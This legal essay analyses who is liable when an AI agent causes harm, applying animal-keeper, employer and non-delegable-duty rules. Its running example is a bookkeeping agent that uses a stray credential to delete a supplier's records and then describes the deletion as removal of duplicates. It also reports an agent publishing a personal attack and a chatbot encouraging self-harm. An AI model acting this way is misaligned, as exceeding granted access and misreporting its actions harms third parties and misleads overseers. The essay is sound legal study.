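It is much less clear that a bookkeeping agent belongs in the same class as a tiger. Ordinary offices use such agents, which suggests that they are already domestic, but the answer depends on which test applies. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel bit a zoo visitor who was feeding it. The judges classed camels as domestic because people all over the world use them to carry loads. Under the Act, the test is instead whether people commonly domesticate the species in the British Islands, so the same camel would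 probably count as dangerous.

The likely severity of the damage is harder to judge for an agent than for an animal. An elephant is strong wherever it goes, but much of an agent's power to do damage comes from the tools and credentials it can use. The same model is fairly harmless if it can only read one folder, but not if it has an administrator's password. Krook suggests that the dangerous class might include agents with known criminal features, agents without safeguards, and open-source models that nobody has properly tested for misuse. Those criteria all concern the model, but a workable definition would also have to cover access, so that a deployer could move its agent out of the dangerous class by narrowing its permissions.

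Krook also describes strict liability as applying when the species is dangerous and the keeper knows it. This combines two branches that the Act keeps separate, since the Act requires the keeper's knowledge only for a tame species.

A small accountancy firm may also be unable to pay $1,000,000. Parliament dealt with this problem for exotic pets in the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, which requires keepers to have a licence from the local authority and insurance against harm to third parties. Without a similar requirement for agents, the supplier could win its case and still not get its money.

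### If agents are a tame species

If agents count as tame, the supplier should be able to meet the first of the Act's three conditions, because losing a whole set of business records is severe damage. To show an unusual characteristic, the supplier will argue that agents do not normally use other people's credentials, but sometimes do when an error blocks their task and a credential is within reach. This closely resembles the argument about horses that bolt only when frightened, and after *Mirvahedy* it would probably succeed. The case in England would therefore depend mostly on what the firm knew.

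| What the careful firm knew | Dangerous species | Tame species, English Act | Tame species, American Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this tendency | Liable | Not liable | Not liable, unless it had reason to know of an abnormal tendency |
| Agents in general do this when blocked | Liable | Liable | Not liable, because the tendency is normal for the category |
| This product does it far more than other agents | Liable | Liable | Liable |

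In the table, deleted records are assumed to be harm that the rules cover. Mulheron lists property damage, and financial loss that follows from it, among the harms recoverable under the English Act. The two American sections cover only physical harm to people, land or tangible property, so an American supplier's claim could fail on this point alone.

An American court would also have to choose the category. A tendency that all AI agents share is normal if the category is "AI agents", so there is no strict liability for it, but the same tendency is abnormal if the category is "office software". The English Act is similarly ambiguous, since it defines "species" to include sub-species and varieties, but the choice matters less there because of the Act's wording about particular circumstances.

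### What a published failure rate tells the keeper

Krook thinks the knowledge test may often defeat claims, because misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer and the user intended) can be random and sporadic. An agent may never have done anything dangerous before. But developers can measure sporadic behaviour and publish the results.

Suppose that the developer of the accountancy firm's agent tested it on 2,000 tasks in which an error blocked the work and a stray credential lay within reach. The agent used the credential in 60 of them, or 3%, and the developer said so in a public report. (These figures are invented.)

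The firm will say that this is too rare to be a characteristic of the agent. *Turnbull v Warrener* gives that argument some support. In that case, a horse wearing an unfamiliar bitless bridle galloped off and threw its rider. According to the bridle's manual, under 1% of horses reacted this way, and two of the three judges doubted whether something so unusual could count as a characteristic. The firm may add that stray credentials and blocking errors seldom coincide. If both occur in one task out of 500, the agent misbehaves in only 0.006% of its tasks.

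The supplier can reasonably reply that when a model misuses credentials in 3% of tests, every copy has the same 3% tendency, which makes it a property of the product, like the known failure rate of a type of brake. By contrast, if fewer than 1% of horses react badly to a bridle, most horses are presumably not the kind that do. A firm whose agent meets this situation 50 times a year has a 78% chance of at least one misuse, if the occasions are independent. Under the wording that decided *Mirvahedy*, the relevant rate is also the one for the particular circumstances, which is 3% rather than 0.006%.

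The supplier must still prove that the firm knew. In England, an unread report on the developer's website would not be enough. But the Act counts the knowledge of an employee who had charge of the animal, so the supplier could succeed if the bookkeeper who ran the agent had read the report. An American court could go a little further, because a person has "reason to know" something if they have information from which a sensible person would infer it. A report that the developer had emailed to the firm might well count as such information, even if nobody had opened it.

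The knowledge also has to be fairly specific. In *McKenny v Foster*, a farmer had just taken a cow's calf away when the cow climbed a high gate, jumped a 12-foot cattle grid and caused a fatal crash. The farmer was not liable, because although the farmer knew that cows become agitated when they lose their calves, the farmer did not know that this cow, or any cow, could do anything like that. A deployer similarly learns very little from a notice that "AI can make mistakes", but can learn almost exactly what to worry about from a figure for the misuse of credentials.

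As Lord Scott pointed out in *Mirvahedy*, the rule oddly makes an ignorant keeper more likely to escape liability than an experienced one. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a deployer that read every safety report would take on more liability than one that read none, and a developer might have less reason to test and publish. A legislature could remove much of the advantage of staying ignorant by treating the deployer as knowing whatever the developer had published about the product.

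### Whether one copy's misconduct gives notice about the others

American lawyers sometimes say that every dog gets one free bite, because the owner has no notice of its temperament until it bites someone. If each copy of an agent counts as a new dog, 100,000 firms that use the same product each escape liability for the first harm their copy causes.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show in *How to Count AIs* how hard it can be to count AI agents. They imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. To solve this, they propose a new kind of company, which humans would own and AI systems would run, so that each action could be traced to an owner.

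A court can avoid most of this puzzle if it only needs to decide what a keeper knew. Copies of a model start with identical weights, so one copy's misconduct is good evidence of what the others would do in similar conditions. A dog's bite is poor evidence about other dogs because they differ in temperament and upbringing. Under the English Act, a court could treat the product as the species and apply *Welsh v Stokes*, in which the keepers' general knowledge of horses was enough to meet the knowledge requirement.

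How much one incident shows about another agent depends on how similar the agents and their conditions are. The deletion at PocketOS is strong evidence about the same coding agent, running on the same model, with access to a similarly powerful token. It is weaker evidence about that model inside another company's bookkeeping product, which may have different instructions and tools. It is still weaker evidence about the next version of the model, because further training could have made the tendency better or worse. An agent that builds up its own memory over months of work may also come to behave differently from other copies, in which case its own record matters more.

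### Lior's objections

Several writers proposed the animal analogy before today's AI agents existed. Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu applied it to robots in *Robots as Animals* (2009). Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins compared self-driving cars with dogs in *Sit, Stay, Drive* (2013). Kate Darling argued in her book *The New Breed* (2021) that robots are better compared with animals than with people.

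Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, finds the comparison with animals intuitive but rejects it, preferring to treat the AI system like an employee whose employer pays for its wrongs. One of her objections is that distinguishing wild from domestic animals adds nothing, because the keeper will most likely be strictly liable either way. This is wrong when the keeper does not know of the danger. In *Whippey v Jones*, a Great Dane bounded up to a runner and knocked him down a slope, breaking his ankle. The dog had never done more than bark at people from a distance, and the runner lost his case. He would have won if the animal had been from a wild species, such as a tiger. A careful deployer whose agent causes its first accident is in the same position as the dog's owner.

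Lior also thinks that any classification of AI systems would be arbitrary, because all of them are domesticated, in the sense that somebody trained them for a task, yet all are opaque and unpredictable. This is partly right, as the trouble with bookkeeping agents shows. But the line between wild and domestic animals was never very natural either, as the camel shows. Judges and legislators drew it anyway, and they could draw one for agents by listing particular models and kinds of access.

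Her remaining objection is that people build AI systems to serve human ends, whereas animals have needs and desires of their own that make them unpredictable. The contrast is weaker for working animals, since people have long bred and trained dogs for particular jobs. It also matters little to the supplier whether its records disappeared because of an animal's desires or a model's training. But the objection does expose a more serious problem. Someone designed the AI system, and the rule for animals was not written with such a person in mind.

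### The missing designer

Nobody designed the Henleys' horses. A breeder can choose a horse's parents but not how it will respond to fright, and usually stops being its keeper when the buyer takes it away. The law of animals could therefore hold only the keeper liable without excusing anyone who had much more control than the keeper. But if a court holds only the deployer of an AI agent liable, it excuses the developer, which chose the agent's training and built-in limits.

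The rule might reach some developers by another route. A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, and a developer that sells access to a model normally still owns the model and often runs it too. It is more like a riding school that hires out a horse, or the owner in *Flack v Hudson* who let someone else ride hers, than a breeder who has sold one. On a literal reading of the Act, the developer and the accountancy firm could both be keepers, and the supplier could sue either of them.

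This would help the supplier, but it would make a developer's liability depend on who hosts the model, when it should depend on how the developer built it. A company that ran a carefully built model on its own servers would be liable as a keeper. A company that released a recklessly built model for anyone to download would look like the breeder and escape liability.

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, objects to strict liability for the opposite reason. He argues that it may burden users of AI-based robots too heavily, because such robots are partly meant to act in ways that nobody can fully foresee. He would instead presume negligence against anyone who failed to meet set duties to monitor the robot, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching it. Those who met these duties would face only ordinary tort rules.

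This list is more useful than the animal rule in one respect, because it separates jobs that different companies can do. The accountancy firm can watch its agent and stop it, but only the developer can retrain the model. Under the animal rule, a court can make the firm pay the supplier $1,000,000 for choosing to keep the agent, but it has no reason to consider whether the developer could have built a safer one.

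## The employer's rule: respondeat superior

American lawyers call an employer's vicarious liability for its employees respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". As with the rule for keepers of animals, a defendant can be liable despite having been careful. But judges developed respondeat superior for workers, who take instructions in words, use their own judgement and sometimes do things that nobody asked for. In these respects, an AI agent is more like an employee than an animal.

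The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or had a relationship with the defendant very like employment, that this person committed a tort, and that the tort had a close enough connection with the job.

Suppose a court applied this rule to the careful version of the accountancy example, in which the firm is not liable in negligence. If the supplier proved all three things, the firm would owe it $1,000,000. The supplier would not have to prove that the firm knew of the agent's tendency to misuse credentials, as it would under the rule for tame animals. But it would have to prove that the agent behaved wrongly, which the rule for tame animals does not require.

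In *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), a case about abuse by members of a religious order who taught at a school, Lord Phillips explained why the law makes an innocent employer pay. The employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance. The employee was doing the employer's work, and the employer created the risk by assigning it. The employer also had some control over the employee. Most of these reasons apply at least as strongly to a business that uses an AI agent, and the first applies more strongly because the agent has no money. The rule need not ruin deployers. On the invented figures used earlier, insurance would cost each careful firm about $200 a year plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

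### The right to control

An independent contractor, such as a plumber, decides how to do the work, and the customer is normally not liable for the plumber's wrongs. An employee works under someone else's direction. To tell them apart, judges traditionally asked whether the defendant had the right to control how the person worked, not just what work they did.

A defendant can have the right to control someone without using it. A haulage company cannot watch a driver who is 200 miles away, and its managers may be worse drivers, but it is entitled to tell the driver which route to take and when to rest. The right must cover the conduct that caused the harm. Lior quotes *Kerl v Rasmussen* (2004), in which Wisconsin's highest court required "control or the right to control" the other party's physical conduct. A fast-food chain's franchisee employed a prisoner on work release, who walked out of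 the restaurant and shot two people. The chain was not liable for the franchisee's supervision of him, because it set standards for the business but had no right to manage the restaurant's staff from day to day.

With human workers, the right to control and control in fact usually go together, because an employer can dismiss someone who keeps ignoring instructions. With an AI agent, a deployer can have the right without control in fact. The accountancy firm can tell its agent which files to open, forbid any method it dislikes and switch the agent off mid-task, but it cannot make sure that the agent obeys. If the right is what counts, the firm gains little here by arguing that it could not control the agent, since an employer could say the same of a headstrong salesman.

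The firm's right to control the agent has gaps, since the firm is not allowed to change the model or, usually, the application builder's instructions to it. Modern judges might not worry much about these gaps. A surgeon may be an employee even though a hospital manager cannot tell the surgeon how to cut, and Lord Phillips accepted in 2012 that control now mostly means the power to direct what an employee does.

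*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) lists other facts that Canadian judges consider, such as whether the worker supplies the equipment, hires helpers, bears financial risk and can make a profit. An AI agent on its own has no business and nothing to gain or lose, which makes it look like an employee. But the agent and its supplier together look like a contractor, because they bring their own equipment, serve thousands of customers and charge for the work.

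### Frolics, detours and forbidden acts

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does during working hours. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving a cart knocked a man down in London, and the master argued that the servant had no work-related reason to be in that street. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had gone out of his way while on the master's business (which lawyers call a detour), but not if he was "on a frolic of his own".

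An employee can disobey an instruction without being on a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and overturned the rival's bus. The company had expressly forbidden this, but it was still liable because the driver was doing his assigned work, though improperly. The accountancy firm would have the same difficulty if it had told its agent not to touch anyone else's records, because the agent deleted the records to finish the reconciliation, which was the firm's own task.

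An employee's private motive can take an act outside the rule. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against his employer published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The company had given him the data so that he could pass it to its external auditors. The UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not doing the company's business.

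Lior points out that an AI system, unlike a human servant, has no life outside the job and serves its principal whenever it is switched on. She adds that it typically fails through excessive loyalty, taking extreme measures to complete a task. On this view, an agent's wrongs would almost always fall within the scope of its job.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They discuss respondeat superior mainly as a way to hold the AI provider liable, and argue that it does not fit because courts decide whether conduct was part of the job by looking at things like drunkenness and personal motives, which software lacks. This seems too pessimistic. If an exception depends on private motives and the worker has none, a court can still apply the rule, and the exception will rarely apply.

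Huberman offers a test that does not depend on motive. He relies on *Ira S. Bushey v United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor, returning to his ship in a dry dock, turned some wheels on the dock's wall for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay because drunken sailors regularly crossed the dock, which made such damage a characteristic risk of running a ship. Huberman would ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of giving the agent its particular task. Deleting records is plainly a risk of giving software a task that involves them.

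Huberman's example of harm outside the job is less convincing. A self-driving car that has learned to save energy starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery, and the fumes kill someone. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the risks of driving, in which case the deployer would not be liable. But the stranger the failure, the harder it is for the victim to prove that anyone was careless. A test that excludes strange failures would therefore exclude some of the victims who most need such a rule.

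### Whether software can commit a tort

The requirement that the employee commit a tort is a more serious obstacle. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and only a legal person can owe such a duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person and so commits no tort. If a human bookkeeper deletes a supplier's records, the employer is vicariously liable for the bookkeeper's tort, but software that deletes them has committed no tort for which the employer could be vicariously liable.

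American agency law leads to the same result. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021), a working paper from Singapore, quotes the commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which neither an inanimate object nor an animal can be a principal or an agent. In one of the commentary's examples, a child uses a computer to buy things online with a parent's permission. The child can bind the parent to the purchases, but the computer is not the parent's agent, "because it is not a person".

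One English case comes close to making an employer liable without a liable employee. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked in the same pub, and she fell through a trapdoor that he had carelessly left open. Spouses could not then sue each other for such injuries, but the Court of Appeal allowed her to sue their employer. The supplier's inability to sue the AI agent therefore does not matter, but it does matter that the husband had done something wrong and was merely protected from a claim. In *Staveley Iron v Jones* (1956), the House of Lords treated the employer's vicarious liability as depending on the employee's negligence.

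The taskforce's conclusion is therefore probably right about the present law, but it is a weaker argument against changing that law. Judges have already extended vicarious liability beyond employees, as in the 2012 case, where the teachers had no contract of employment with their religious order. None of Lord Phillips's reasons for the rule depends on the worker being a legal person.

Seng and Tan think no change is necessary. They would treat an AI agent as its deployer's instrument, like a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from a shop. If the dog collects beer, the owner has to pay, because the owner has bought it through the dog. When an instrument causes harm, however, they would hold the owner liable only for carelessness in selecting, testing, operating or monitoring it. That is ordinary negligence, so the careful accountancy firm would owe the supplier nothing.

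Together, these rules protect a seller who deals with the firm's agent more than a stranger the agent harms. If the agent orders a thousand boxes of paper by mistake, the firm may have to pay for them however careful it was, but if the agent destroys a stranger's records, the firm pays only if it was careless. Reliance is a reason for some difference, since the seller relies on what looks like a real order and the stranger relies on nothing. But the stranger never chose to deal with the agent, which is hardly a reason to give the stranger less protection.

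Seng and Tan also argue that AI agents are not truly autonomous, because they act within limits that people have set. They cite a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that commentators first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. In Seng and Tan's view, the program was still working within parameters that humans had defined. Even if they are right, this doesn't settle which people set the limits that matter. In the accountancy example, the developer and the firm each set some of them.

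Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly, despite their title. They use it to identify harms that software should prevent. For instance, the supplier's API (application programming interface), through which other programs send it requests, could refuse to delete anything without a second confirmation. They also want developers to draw on an agent's duty of loyalty when training models. These measures could prevent many deletions, but someone would still have to pay for the rest.

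### Judging an act without a mind

Huberman accepts that an AI agent is not a person. He proposes a new category, the "pure legal agent", whose acts can make its deployer liable but which has no rights or duties of its own. A court would ask only whether the agent's conduct met the standard of a reasonable person, so nobody would need to inspect the software. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has driven negligently if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign.

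He illustrates the idea with three examples of crane accidents from the law professor Ryan Abbott. In one, a human operator mistakes the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passer-by. In another, the operator does everything right but a defective crane tips over. In the third, a computer operates the crane and makes the same mistake as the first operator. Current law treats the computer's mistake like the defective crane. Abbott thinks it is more like the human operator's, because the computer has replaced the operator and made the same error.

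Huberman admits that this involves a fiction. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the best way to beat a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. This works whether or not the computer really wants anything. Huberman would have judges treat AI agents the same way, without deciding whether they have minds.

The fiction is a smaller departure from existing law than it looks, because liability in negligence already depends little on a person's state of mind. The learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston* was negligent even though she was doing her best. A court could similarly ask whether what the accountancy firm's agent did would have been a wrong if a human bookkeeper had done it. A bookkeeper who came across a supplier's password and used it to wipe the supplier's records, just to clear an error message, would have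 no defence.

The test would not make the firm liable for every loss. Suppose the supplier had sent its password with a request to delete some duplicate entries, but had listed the wrong entries by mistake. A careful bookkeeper would have deleted them too, so the agent would have done nothing wrong and the supplier would bear the loss. Huberman considers this limit essential because making deployers pay for all harm from their agents would be absolute liability, which he regards as foreign to tort law.

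Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. In the careful version of the example, the agent described the deletion to an employee as the removal of duplicate entries. A human who said this knowing it was false would have committed deceit. Huberman wants to avoid asking whether the agent "knew". The supplier can usually rely on negligence instead, which does not require a lie.

A human standard may also be too low. An agent might compare 10,000 records in a few seconds and notice a conflict that no bookkeeper would have found. If an agent missed that conflict, a court that compared it with a bookkeeper would excuse it, even if most other agents would have done better. But a standard based on other agents would require some agreement about what a competent agent does. Cheong and colleagues point out that there is none, because benchmarks rank models without defining acceptable conduct.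 Courts developed the standards for doctors and drivers case by case, and would probably have to do the same for agents.

Huberman also notes that an employer that has paid for an employee's wrong can in theory recover the money from the employee, but a deployer cannot recover it from an AI agent, which has no assets. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his own father, and the employer's insurers used the employer's right of recovery to make the driver pay. Unless legislators required insurance for the agent itself, the deployer would have to seek the money from another company.

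### Whose employee the agent would be

The rule was simpler to apply when one employer hired, trained and directed each worker. With an AI agent, the developer does the training and the deployer assigns the work. Huberman sees an argument for treating either one as the employer, because the agent pursues the user's goals but also behaves as its designers prepared it to. He does not choose between them, so he leaves open whether the accountancy firm is the employer, which is the question that matters most to the firm.

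Lior compares two ways of choosing who is liable for an AI agent's actions. One is to choose whoever sent the agent on its task, an approach she associates with Israel's statute on agency. She prefers to choose whoever is best able to monitor and guide the agent, which she bases on American law. That could be its developer, owner or user, and several of them could be liable together. She expects it to be the developer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often as its use spreads. She may be right about supervision, but wider use of a model does not make a deployer any more able to retrain it.

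Lior's examples show how the choice of principal would depend on the facts. In 2016, a security robot ran over a small child at a Californian shopping centre. Assuming that the centre owned the robot and chose its route, Lior would treat the centre as the principal. If the designer had also known of the fault and failed to update the software, she would hold both liable. If a hacker had taken over the robot, she would sooner hold the designer liable than the owner, because the owner could have done little to prevent the attack. An accountancy firm whose agent obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email could make the same argument. Judging each case separately is flexible, but a victim would often have to sue several companies to find out which was the employer.

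English judges have dealt with a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins and Griffith* (1947), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver worked the crane carelessly and injured a man. The stevedores could tell the driver which cargo to move, but not how to handle the controls. The House of Lords held that the harbour board remained liable as the driver's employer, and that a lender would escape liability only in exceptional circumstances. Under the hire contract, the driver was the stevedores' servant, but this did not defeat the injured man's claim against the board.

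The developer is in some ways like the harbour board. It prepared the worker, hires it out to many customers and lets each choose the task. The agent's use of a stray credential was part of how it did the job, which the developer shaped. The case also suggests that a developer could not avoid the supplier's claim just by stating in its terms that customers are responsible for whatever the agent does.

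The comparison is imperfect because the accountancy firm had more say over the agent's methods than the stevedores had over the driver's. The firm could have told the agent never to use a credential that nobody had given it. The harbour board also remained the driver's employer and could discipline him afterwards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can similarly change or withdraw it, but a developer that has released the model for anyone to download cannot.

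Later judges accepted that two companies can both be liable for what one worker does, which suits divided control better. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate helping to install air conditioning in a factory crawled through some ducting and broke part of the sprinkler system, which flooded the factory. One company employed the mate and had supplied him, along with a fitter, to a second company, which had its own supervisor on site. The Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable, although lawyers had assumed since the 1820s that a worker could have only one employer for that purpose.

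The two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who had been entitled to stop the mate from doing what he did, and found that both the fitter and the supervisor had. Lord Justice Rix asked whether the mate was so much a part of both businesses that both should answer for him. In the 2012 case, the Supreme Court approved of dual liability and held both the religious order and the school's managers liable.

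On either approach, the supplier would have a good argument that the developer and the accountancy firm were both employers. The firm could have insisted on approving every use of a credential, and the developer could have trained the agent not to use credentials it came across, or built in a limit to stop it. The agent was doing the firm's bookkeeping, and supplying such agents is the developer's business. The employer's rule fits these facts better than the rule for animals, because a court would not have to pretend that only one company had control. But it would work only if judges or legislators first accepted that an AI agent's conduct can count as a tort.

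### Tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift

*Acting with AI*, a paper from June 2026, applies different rules to different kinds of interaction. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together, and examines where the agent departed from the plan its user had authorised.

When someone uses AI purely as a tool, they control each step, as they would with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. In joint planning, the person and the agent divide the work. Usually the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, but sometimes the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with another or starts doing something that nobody could trace back to the person's request.

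The paper's main example of joint planning is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a way of achieving his goal, though a terrible one. The paper's example of drift is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, although the user never asked for this.

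A court would use the agent's log to classify the harmful step, rather than the whole incident, by answering four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of stated sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without asking for confirmation?

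In the basic version of the accountancy example, the firm set a goal, and the agent made the deletion to clear an error that stood in the way. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it and did something irreversible to a third party without asking. *Acting with AI* would class this as joint planning by unauthorised means. It would then compare the agent with an independent contractor, because the firm specified the result and left the method to the agent. Liability should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide capabilities, and not automatically on the user. But the accountancy firm is both a user that set a goal and a deployer that granted permissions, so this does not settle whether the firm would have to pay.

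If the log showed drift instead, the paper would treat the agent as on a frolic, so the user would not be liable and the victim would have a product liability claim against the developer. Huberman would hold the deployer liable in many such cases, because an unauthorised act can still be a characteristic risk of the task.

A single incident can involve both joint planning and drift. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. *Acting with AI* identifies joint planning when the operator delegated the work, a shift towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and a joint-planning problem again when it published the post without confirmation.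 The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored any warning signs.

Classifying each step is sensible, but it depends heavily on the log. Under the paper's proposal, whoever controls the logging should keep proper records, and courts could draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing. But even a complete log may mislead. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models wrote plausible explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. A court would see joint planning if the accountancy firm's agent wrote "clear the invoice error" before deleting the records, but might see drift if it wrote "tidy the supplier's database". The wording could therefore change which rule decides who pays, even though the act and the loss were the same.

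### When the hirer goes free

The comparison with an independent contractor is the most attractive for a deployer. In *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), an early example, two sisters owned a carriage but hired the horses and a driver from a stable owner. They always had the same driver, and he wore their livery. One day he left the horses unattended to return his hat to the house, and they bolted and caused an accident. The sisters were not liable, because the driver was the stable owner's servant, not theirs.

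The rule is still good law. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), Barclays had sent job applicants to a self-employed doctor for medical examinations, and many later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. The bank had arranged the appointments and supplied the form he filled in, but that did not make him anything like an employee.

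The accountancy firm would argue that it too hired a service and left the provider to decide how to perform it. Its lack of control over the model would then be the reason it does not have to pay, but that lack is irrelevant if only the right to control matters. *Acting with AI* passes rather quickly over the difference between exercising control and having the right to it. A person who gives an agent only a goal has not controlled the method, but may still have had every right to control it. A bookkeeper does not become a contractor because the employer says only to "sort out the invoices".

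The comparison also depends on who the contractor is. The victim of a careless plumber can sue the plumber, and the victim in *Quarman* could sue the stable owner. If the AI agent itself is the contractor, the hirer is not liable and no one replaces it as defendant. The comparison makes sense only if the contractor is the company that supplies the agent, and the victim still needs a legal ground for making that company pay.

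How the firm bought the service could affect who is liable. If the firm had sent its invoices to an outside bookkeeping company that ran an agent on its own computers, the bookkeeping company would be the deployer and the firm would be an ordinary customer. In the worked case, the firm ran the agent on its own accounts, chose the files it could reach and could stop it at any moment, so the arrangement looks much less like hiring an independent contractor such as a plumber.

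If courts treated deployers as hirers, a firm that gave its agent detailed instructions and approved its actions would look more like an employer than one that left its agent unsupervised. The more careful firm would therefore run a greater risk of vicarious liability. Negligence law would partly correct this, because a hirer is still liable for its own carelessness, including in choosing a contractor. The independent-contractor rule also has exceptions that keep a hirer liable for certain work no matter who does it.

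## Duties that cannot be handed to a contractor

A hospital that treats a patient through an agency nurse is liable if the nurse is careless, even if it chose the agency well and does not employ the nurse. This is an exception to the rule that protects people who hire independent contractors. The hospital owes the patient a non-delegable duty, meaning it must see that care is taken even when it gives the task to someone else.

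The term "non-delegable duty" is a little misleading, because a hospital that has one can delegate the work, and usually has to, but remains liable for it. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on a house cut carelessly into the wall it shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn said that the owner who had hired the builder could make the builder promise to cover the loss, but remained liable to the neighbour.

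A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of this kind, that the defendant gave someone else a task the duty covered, and that this person's carelessness in the task caused the harm. The defendant has then broken its own duty, because it owed the claimant careful work and the claimant did not get it.

Under vicarious liability, the defendant pays for another person's breach of duty, even if it owed the claimant no duty itself. Lady Hale illustrated how this differs from a non-delegable duty in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). She imagined three ten-year-olds, each injured in a school swimming lesson because a teacher or lifeguard was careless. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, which has a contractual obligation to secure her safety. Belinda's school employs its own swimming staff and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's state-funded school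 buys in the lessons from an outside business, so Clara can sue the school only if it owed her a non-delegable duty.

### Five features of a non-delegable duty

The real claimant in *Woodland* was in Clara's position. In July 2000, she got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex, and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and lifeguard came from a business called Direct Swimming Services, not from the council responsible for the school. The lower courts struck out her claim that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court restored it and sent the case back for a judge to find the facts.

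Lord Sumption put aside the cases about dangerous work and public roads, and found five features in the rest:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection, as children, patients and prisoners do.
2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care, and a court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
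3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
4. The defendant has given a third party a task that is an integral part of the duty, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in that very task, not in something incidental to it.

This list does not help a deployer that cannot control its AI agent. An earlier judge had suggested that a non-delegable duty arises only where the defendant controls the place in which the claimant is injured. Lord Sumption disagreed, saying that what matters is control over the claimant. As for control over the contractor's work, the defendant is liable "in spite of the fact that he may have none". Once a hospital owes a patient this kind of duty, its inability to inspect or retrain a model is no defence.

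But the duty is fairly narrow. In *Myton v Woods* (1980), an education authority was not liable for the carelessness of a taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority only had to arrange the transport, not provide it. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a hospital sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory and was not liable for the laboratory's mistake, because the hospital was not treating the patient.

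### A brake defect that only a mechanic could see

The claimants in these English cases all had some connection with the defendant, but American judges have gone further in protecting strangers. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she ran into Kathleen Maloney's stationary car. About three months earlier, a garage had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel and later burst without warning. A mechanic inspecting the brakes would have noticed the problem, but Rath had no reason to know of it.

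Chief Justice Traynor accepted that Rath had not been careless but still held her liable. California's Vehicle Code required working brakes, and he ruled that her duty to maintain them carefully was non-delegable. He relied on two sections of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Section 423 covers activities that threaten "a grave risk of serious bodily harm or death" unless someone carefully maintains the equipment. Section 424 covers people required by statute or regulation to provide particular safeguards.

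Californian judges had already recognised many other non-delegable duties. Landowners had to keep their property reasonably safe, and general contractors had to construct buildings safely. Anyone who hired a contractor for work that was bound to endanger people unless someone took special precautions had to see that the contractor took care.

Traynor gave practical reasons for adding brakes to the list. The owner benefits most from the car and chooses the garage. The owner can also insist on a garage that has money, demand an indemnity from it and buy liability insurance. But Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. Accidents often have several causes, and he thought only the legislature could work out in advance who should be strictly liable to whom.

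Rath's position was very similar to a deployer's. She used a machine that could hurt other people, only a specialist could see its defect, and she had done what a sensible owner would do.

### The NHS trust and the diagnostic tool

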